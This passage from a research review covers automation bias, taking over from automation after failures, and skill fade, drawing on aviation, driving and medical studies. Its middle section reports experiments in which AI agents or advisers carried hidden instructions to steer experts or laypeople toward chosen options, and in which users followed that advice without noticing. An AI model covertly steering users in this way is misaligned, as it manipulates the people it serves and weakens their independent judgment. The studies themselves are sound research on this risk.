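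Institutions can fail in the same way. Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran its local branches. Many officials believed the system's figures even though it was improbable that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft. Automation bias is only part of the explanation. One researcher they quote blames a "gross failure of management", and an organisation that defends its software for years has motives that students in flight-simulator experiments don't have.

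### Experience

Radiology offers a good test of whether expertise protects people from accepting wrong advice, because researchers can plant errors in cases with known answers. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were right, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

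Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the very experienced about 45%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group, which had only five members, was then wrong more often than not.

When an aid misses something, it may also harm skilled people's performance more than that of others. An article in The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who worked with and without older detection software, which marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they had the software. A reader who would have found a faint tumour alone can dismiss it because the software didn't mark it, whereas a weaker reader would have missed it either way.

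Newer systems explain their advice in fluent prose, and doctors still follow it when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six cases with chatbot recommendations to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound recommendations.

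Doctors can also be skeptical of machines. In an experiment with 372 Danish general practitioners, an AI diagnosis of a urinary tract infection changed their estimates less than an equally accurate rapid test did, according to *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026), from the German economics institute DIW Berlin. Ignoring good advice can do harm as well. And someone who distrusts AI diagnoses in general may still be swayed by a wrong one that comes with a plausible argument.

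### The coin-flip trial

The tasks in all these experiments had a right answer, but much of the work that professionals now share with AI agents involves choices where competent people differ. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert makes the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026) tested that assumption in a randomised trial using Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code.

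Fifty analysts took part, all of whom worked in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. They analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The board would extend the service to all farms only if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, and would otherwise discontinue it. The board had not defined productivity, so the analysts had to choose a definition and make several other choices before they could produce an estimate. Turner (2026) sets out the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

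| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Compare the farms directly, adjusting for their differences |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled in the service | The whole membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |

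For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The same procedure applied to the final recommendation. The analysts did not know this, and none guessed it, as the German site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

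On the four analytical decisions, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be 50%, because the coin that decided the agent's side would match the analyst's own preference half the time. People chose an option roughly 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative. That difference, 72 percentage points, was the researchers' main measure.

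KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its side before the analyst took a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Having an opinion first did not protect most of those the agent disagreed with, but asking people to commit to a view before they see the machine's is still a plausible remedy, because a passing remark to an agent is a weak commitment.

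The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, and the result was statistically uncertain (p = 0.069, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if the lean had no effect). But the agent could still sway the recommendation without arguing for one, because each analytical choice could move the estimate by several percentage points and the board's threshold was only 3–4%. In an additional analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service from the four coin flips alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%, but it fits this explanation.

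When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated an argument that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, although the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have known that the agent influenced them, since people convinced by a good argument naturally give it as their reason, whoever thought of it. But people are also poor at noticing such influence. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listed prices of houses. The prices swayed estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it.

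The trial shows that experts defer to an agent, but not that they defer *because* it is a machine. No group worked with a human colleague who argued for randomly chosen options, and an articulate colleague might have been nearly as persuasive. The trial's other limitations are less important. It used one task with made-up data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

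The agent also seems to have been useful. Eleven other analysts did the task without it, and 55% of their analyses (six of 11) had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% (three of 50) of those done with the agent, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Their median time was also longer, at 90 minutes against 65. A gap in flaws that wide is unlikely to be luck, but *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 新智元, reports that the 11 had chosen to work without the agent. They may have differed from the rest in skill or familiarity with the tools, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the agent.

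### What a signature is worth

Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not an error. An analyst with no strong preference loses nothing by accepting its suggestion. The 86% is therefore not a failure rate, and it is not comparable to the 65% of bad advice that Skitka's students followed.

The analysts' agreement was still poor evidence that the agent had chosen the better option for the cooperative. A board takes a specialist's signature on a report as a sign that a second person has weighed the choices. But the signature is weaker evidence the more often the specialist would have signed the opposite recommendation. Here the analysts would usually have accepted whichever option the coin had selected, so the board was in effect getting only the agent's opinion.

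We can't tell from the trial whether the same analysts would have rejected a bad option, because the agent never argued for one, but other research gives some reason to worry. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. Some of the advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. Those advisers shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions, and most people still called them helpful, as Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports. These people were not experts judging work in their own field, and experts may do better. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Iqbal and colleagues watched 20 professionals use an agent on a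 data-science test that a large company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, so they finished less of the test.

Reviewers who look for mistakes will miss the influence that the coin-flip trial measured, because each choice is sound on its own. The influence also doesn't require anyone to plant a preference. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it settled on the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. If analysts at ten organisations each studied the same question with this agent, their reports would probably agree, and a reader could easily mistake the agreement for ten independent confirmations.

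## Why taking over after a failure goes badly

The analysts in the coin-flip trial spent about an hour on their work, and pausing to think did no harm. A pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected may have less than a minute to respond. In a *takeover*, a person must resume control from an automated system. They have to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, choose an action and carry it out, and they can lose time or make a mistake at each step.

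People notice a failure quickly if an alarm sounds, but may not notice it at all otherwise. In two driving-simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 participants, drivers responded quickly to a stop sign or a pedestrian but often failed to react when the automation itself failed. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as Bainbridge warned. In 1985 the autopilot of a China Airlines 747 over the Pacific kept the aircraft from rolling after one engine lost power. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the plane rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) cites this near-crash as a case in which the crew did not know the state of their aircraft because the autopilot had been compensating.

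The best figures for how quickly people take over come from research on automated cars. In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of takeovers. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond, in which time a car going 70 miles an hour travels about 85 metres. The averages for different test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were quicker when the situation was urgent, when they could hear or feel the warning, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower if they had been holding a phone or looking at something other than the road.

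Those times end when the driver acts, for example by braking or turning the wheel, but understanding the traffic takes longer. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, and then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan. The placements improved as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and judgements of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who responds in 2.7 seconds may therefore be steering without knowing what is in the next lane.

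Having less time also affects what people choose to do. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases, but those with five seconds braked more and checked their blind spots less. People can also choose the right action but carry it out badly. Holly Russell and colleagues found in 2016 that drivers needed time to adjust their steering if the car's speed or steering response had changed since they last held the wheel. These drivers drove regularly, so skill decay would add to the problem.

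### Watching and doing

Rebuilding a picture of the situation is the hardest of the four steps to speed up. Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which most researchers use, separates perceiving the facts from understanding them, and a person can do the first without the second. Endsley's company, SA Technologies, lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 into a mountain near Strasbourg as a possible case of pilots mistaking which mode the automation was in. They may have wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees when the aircraft was set to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. A pilot who makes that mistake can read the display correctly and still be wrong about where the aircraft is going.

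In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether automation itself reduces understanding. People made decisions in a simulated car-navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make recommendations. The experiment compared five arrangements, from manual work through advice, approval and veto to full automation.

Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide unaided. People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide and had lower awareness scores than those who had worked manually. The loss was smaller with intermediate levels of automation.

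The awareness scores suggest why. People working with automation knew the basic facts about as well as those working manually, but understood less of what the facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Inattention is a poor explanation, because the participants had no other task to distract them. Choosing a route requires working out how the facts bear on the choice, but someone watching a machine choose can skip that work and not feel that anything is missing. Memory research describes a similar *generation effect*, in which people remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read.

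Kaber and Endsley use the term "passive information processor" for a person who can only accept or reject what another controller does. The term also fits a user who answers an AI agent's approval prompts.

A later experiment complicates the explanation. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 students eliminated coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen, at ten levels of automation. Now and then the automation stopped, and they had to work by hand for a minute. In other sessions, the screen froze and they answered questions that tested their awareness of what was happening. While the automation worked, students did best when they planned the work and the computer carried it out. But they recovered worse from a failure when they had not been carrying out the task themselves. Their awareness scores were,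 if anything, higher at the more automated levels. So people can understand a situation well and still take over badly, perhaps because they are out of practice at the actions, and testing only their awareness would not reveal the problem.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. An alarm sounded, but the crew had no earlier warning.

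One co-pilot immediately said he had the controls. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other co-pilot said they had lost the airspeed readings. Neither began the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which calls for holding a set nose angle and engine power. Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, a stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the air meets the wing at too steep an angle for the wing to produce enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The co-pilot at the controls mostly kept raising it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection but did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

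The crew noticed the disconnection almost instantly, but they never understood the situation, although the speed readings were wrong for only about a minute. The stall warning added to the confusion. The aircraft's computers reject measurements of the wing's angle to the air when the measured speed is very low, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. It could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which made that action seem wrong.

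The BEA found that the co-pilots had not trained in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. This gap in training is not evidence that they had lost an ability they once had, though later retellings often treat the crash as proof that automation had made pilots forget how to fly. The flight recorder also registered some nose-down inputs, contrary to the popular version in which the pilot holds the stick back all the way to the sea. The BEA reviewed earlier flights that had lost their speed readings while cruising, and those crews had kept control. A sudden takeover at altitude is therefore dangerous, but crews can survive it.

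### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. She had little to do except watch, though Uber also expected operators to check messages on a screen and mark events for its engineers.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board's reconstruction, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the system registered an imminent collision but did nothing for one second, because Uber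 had built in a delay to prevent needless emergency braking. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. She took hold of the wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

Nobody could have taken over in response to that alarm, so the arrangement depended on the operator seeing Herzberg for herself. The Board found that an attentive operator would have had enough time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. This contradicted Tempe's police chief, who had said soon after the crash that it would have been difficult to avoid whether a person or the computer was driving. The Board said the probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk inadequately, supervising its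 operators poorly and failing to guard against their complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The Board's report also contradicts two claims that people still make, that the car never detected Herzberg and that the operator alone was responsible.

An alarm at the first detection would have given an average driver time to respond. But a car that sounded an alarm whenever it could not confidently identify an object would produce constant false alarms, and its operator would soon learn to ignore them. Uber's engineers chose to suppress reactions to uncertain detections and rely on the operator for the rest, so she had to stay attentive through hours when almost nothing happened.

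### More automation, worse recovery

Both accidents involved highly automated systems. Would less automation have left people better prepared? In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that the result always rose with more automation, and −1 that it always fell.

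| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helps as long as it works and hurts when it fails. Wickens and his co-authors call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations show how consistent the pattern is, but not how many seconds or errors an extra degree of automation will add. Four experiments found no effect on awareness, and two found that awareness improved.

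The trade-off looked much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Across the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her co-authors attribute this to the generation effect, meaning that people who still choose the action understand enough to carry on alone. The explanation is plausible, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it seems, because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's own laboratory.

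In the pooled results, each increase in automation seemed to add some risk after a failure. This gives little support to some designers' hope that a moderate degree of automation would generally avoid the problem. Onnasch and her co-authors recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery matters. Most AI agents, including those that ask for approval, leave people a much smaller role than that.

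### The nuclear control-room dispute

Nearly all of the 18 experiments used people new to the task, mostly students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews followed operating procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer support. In each scenario, a valve in the pressure-relief system stuck open, the automated procedure could not continue, and the crew had to deal with the fault. With more automation, the crews were not significantly slower or less successful, their workload did not fall, and their situation awareness scores rose.

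Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections:

- The valve failed, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself.
- The awareness test asked operators which plant readings were important, when what they needed to know in the emergency was the current state of the plant.
- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.
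- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off between routine performance and recovery.

The objection to the awareness test is convincing. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The first objection is less convincing, because automation often fails by reaching a situation it cannot handle, as the procedure system did here. Endsley, who otherwise sided with the critics, accepted in 2024 that the stuck valve was representative of many automation failures. But the stuck valve did not test what happens when the automation gives wrong instructions.

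Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios to increase the chance of detecting an effect, and again found no significant difference in response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This answers much of the complaint about too little data. The lack of a measure of routine performance remains a real gap, but testing whether more automation makes recovery worse does not require one, and that prediction failed here.

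Endsley also pointed to accidents as evidence that the problem affects experts such as trained pilots. By her count, 58% of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents involved people who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. But like Strauch's collection of accidents, her list cannot show how often crews fail or whether the risk rises with the degree of automation.

The trade-off is well supported for novices in laboratory tasks. Nobody has shown that it holds for trained crews with written procedures and colleagues to consult, and one realistic experiment suggests that it may not. The nuclear crews handled a recognisable fault using procedures, which is very different from having a second to take control of a car. An organisation that deploys an AI agent should probably assume that its users resemble the novices, since few of them have licences, simulators or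 rehearsed procedures for when the agent fails.

### When a person cannot be the fallback

Bainbridge advised automating the response wherever failures develop within seconds. The research on takeovers gives a more exact limit, and it holds whoever is right about the lumberjack effect. A person can be the fallback only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to choose + time to act < time until harm

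with both sides counted from the start of the failure. Designers who allow only for reaction time leave out most of the second term. An average is also the wrong figure to use, because many people will be slower. And the time to understand has to be that of someone who has been watching for hours, or doing something else, since that is who will be taking over.

In Tempe, the operator had 0.2 seconds to react after the alarm. The crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes before impact, but only 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and they never correctly understood what was happening. Extra time helps only if the person can get the right information from the displays.

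When a person has too little time to take over, the system has to deal with the failure itself or put itself in a state where nothing gets worse while the person catches up. A driverless car with no safety driver has to be able to stop on its own. An AI agent that waits at an approval prompt leaves its user enough time, but one that acts while its user watches may not. If an agent mistakenly starts deleting 1,000 customer records a second and the user needs a minute to read and understand the log, 60,000 records will be gone before anyone presses stop. A limit on how many records the agent can delete at once would protect the data, and so would a backup.

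## How skills fade when machines do the work

A backup or a limit on deletions gives people time to step in, but that helps only if they can still do the work. Bainbridge predicted that people who only watch a machine would lose the ability to take over from it. Someone who does badly without the machine may have lost a skill they once had, or may never have learned it because the machine was already doing the work when they started. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) calls this second risk "never skilling" in young doctors. It's also possible that the person still has the skill but isn't using it, perhaps because they expect the machine to catch whatever they miss.

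A single poor test result can't show whether someone has lost a skill, never learned it or stopped trying. A lapsed expert may need only a refresher, a newcomer needs the full training, and someone who has stopped trying needs a reason to pay attention. To show that people have lost a skill, researchers need to test them before the automation arrives and again afterwards, under the same conditions and with participants making the same effort, but very few studies do this.

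### Which skills fade first

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, held up surprisingly well if they had learned them thoroughly. But they became significantly worse at cognitive skills, which include remembering the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aircraft is, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something is abnormal. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports a similar finding from Winfred Arthur and colleagues' 1998 review of skill retention, in which skills faded faster for cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than for physical ones.

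Bainbridge expected operators to lose both their feel for the controls and the knowledge behind it, but the feel has lasted longer. This is a problem for people who oversee AI agents, because their work is almost entirely cognitive. A developer who has to repair the billing software without the agent needs to remember how its parts fit together and work out which one is at fault.

### Airline pilots

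Unlike people who have stopped flying, pilots of automated aircraft can switch the automation off for practice, and they are supposed to follow what it does. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether this is enough to maintain their manual flying skills. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off different systems.

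Only two of the pilots said they ever practised flying without either the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. The pilots as a group still flew fairly well with both off. While arriving at the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. They had to use radio beacons and a chart instead. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to operate the equipment. But four failed to set the course for the final approach, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one pilot completed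 the exercise without a significant error.

Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings for those failures. Nearly all the pilots remarked that something was wrong, but when one altimeter gave false readings, only 69% compared it with the others in the cockpit, and 75% strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, as on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

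The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills only if they actively follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but less careful pilots might both daydream more and make more mistakes, regardless of what they had practised. All 16 pilots said they had once had considerable training in beacon navigation, so they had probably lost some of that skill, but we can't tell how much because no one tested them earlier in their careers.

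Hand-flying skills fade too. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, which may be why their pilots seemed to perform better.

Pilots' ability to fly by hand seems to depend on recent practice. Matt Ebbatson and colleagues had airline pilots hand-fly a simulated approach with a failed engine and a shifting crosswind, and reported in 2010 that their handling was related to how much they had flown recently. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who may make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance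 better than total flying experience or the time since flight school.

Short-haul pilots also fly highly automated aircraft, so this comparison is better evidence about practice than about automation. It also suggests that an organisation choosing someone to oversee an AI agent should ask how many years they have done the work themselves and when they last did it.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

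The most widely cited evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The centres used the system only on randomly chosen dates, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

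Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before they started using AI. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

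The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without exposure to AI, so anything else that changed in those months could explain the fall. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were more hurried, detection would fall without any loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues still found a clear drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could adjust only for what the records contained, and for more than a third of patients the records lacked the reason for the examination.

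The results with the AI on are a further reason for doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, fewer than before they had it, although randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but a lower rate of adenomas among the later patients would easily explain it.

Even if the fall was real and exposure to AI caused it, three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to find an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues make nearly the same point when they argue that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to drift over so short a period for other reasons. They suggest the fall occurred because doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors still had the skill but were not fully using it.

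van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and attend to others, and they argue that this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities needed when the tool is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine whether the effect is genuine.

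Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
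|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the periods before and after they used the AI. The study was too small to rule out a modest loss, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If a dip in performance disappeared once doctors stopped using AI altogether, that would mean they had kept their skill.

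*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the system. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. Doctors may well lose skill over years of constantly using AI, but the colonoscopy research has not shown this.

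### Learning with an AI assistant

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 software developers, most of them junior, who were learning Trio, an unfamiliar programming library. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, and the others had only documentation and web search. Everyone completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz on the concepts they had used.

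According to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, developers who had an AI assistant scored around 50%, against 65% for those without one. The developers with the assistant did not finish significantly faster on average. Engineer's Codex, a software blog, reports that the gap was largest on debugging, the skill a developer most needs when an AI's code goes wrong.

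How developers used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, InfoQ (2026) reports. But the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have been the ones who asked conceptual questions. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, but those who found the puzzles hard may also have been more likely to ask.

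Shen and Tamkin tested developers right after one session, so the trial can't show whether the gap would last or close with more experience. Their assistant also left the developers more to do than a current agent would. Beginners might learn even less with an agent that can complete the whole task, though the trial did not test this.

Good results can hide fading skills. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. The paper argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI but gain different amounts of skill, depending on whether the AI replaces their practice or adds to it. Supervised contests that ban AI seem to admit programmers who used it to add to their practice and exclude those who used it as a replacement. An employer who sees only AI-assisted work has no such test to separate the two groups.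 *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly argues that, across the economy, data on AI use record people applying the skills they have, but not whether they are forming new ones. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

### Better checkers, weaker reserves

Employers largely decide how much practice people get. Li Gan and Eric Gan model this decision for an organisation where people and an automated checker look for errors together, for instance in changes to important software. In their model, the organisation foresees that skill will fade, bears the full cost of every error it misses, and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its expected costs.

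The model uses the measure of sensitivity from the search-task studies, and the square of sensitivity is a simple sum:

sensitivity² = 0.25 + K + G

K is the skill people have gained from practice and training, G is the information from the checker, and 0.25 is what people could detect without special training. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of correct changes, the share of errors it catches is Φ(sensitivity − 1.645), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

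Better checkers reduce how much human skill improves detection. If staff have a skill of 5.12, that skill raises detection from about 47% to 87% with a weak checker (G = 2.25), but only from 99.1% to 99.9% with a strong one (G = 16). Practice still costs the same but now adds less than one percentage point, so the organisation cuts back on it.

Gan and Gan simulated organisations with three different checkers. The figures are model results, not measurements of real organisations.

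| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill (K) | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (G = 2.25) | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate (G = 6.25) | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong (G = 16) | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over a long period, the organisation with the strong checker misses fewer errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. But during interruptions it misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. The long-run averages hold only if errors are no more common when the checker is down. They might be more common, because one change to the software could both introduce errors and disable the checker, or an attacker could wait for an interruption.

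Organisations that don't bear the full harm of their errors have a reason to keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. Staff can catch more errors during an interruption if the organisation accepts more false alarms. With the strong checker, letting staff wrongly flag 20% of correct changes rather than 5% raises the share of errors they catch at the start from 21.5% to 50.6%.

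The result depends on the checker being a substitute for human expertise. Some tools give experts more to work with, and a better tool of that kind could make expertise more valuable. In the model, this can happen when the limit on false alarms is strict and the checker is weak. Nobody has tested the mechanism in a real organisation, and Gan and Gan acknowledge that the evidence from colonoscopy and aviation does not isolate it. They also assume that people know when the checker has failed. If it fails silently, staff will keep trusting it and may not start rebuilding their skill.

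### How large a reserve to keep

If an organisation waits until the checker fails to retrain people, they will have to make decisions before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan give an example with invented figures. Suppose the work requires a skill of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. Staff who start at 1 have enough skill for the first decision but not for the next three, when their skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729.

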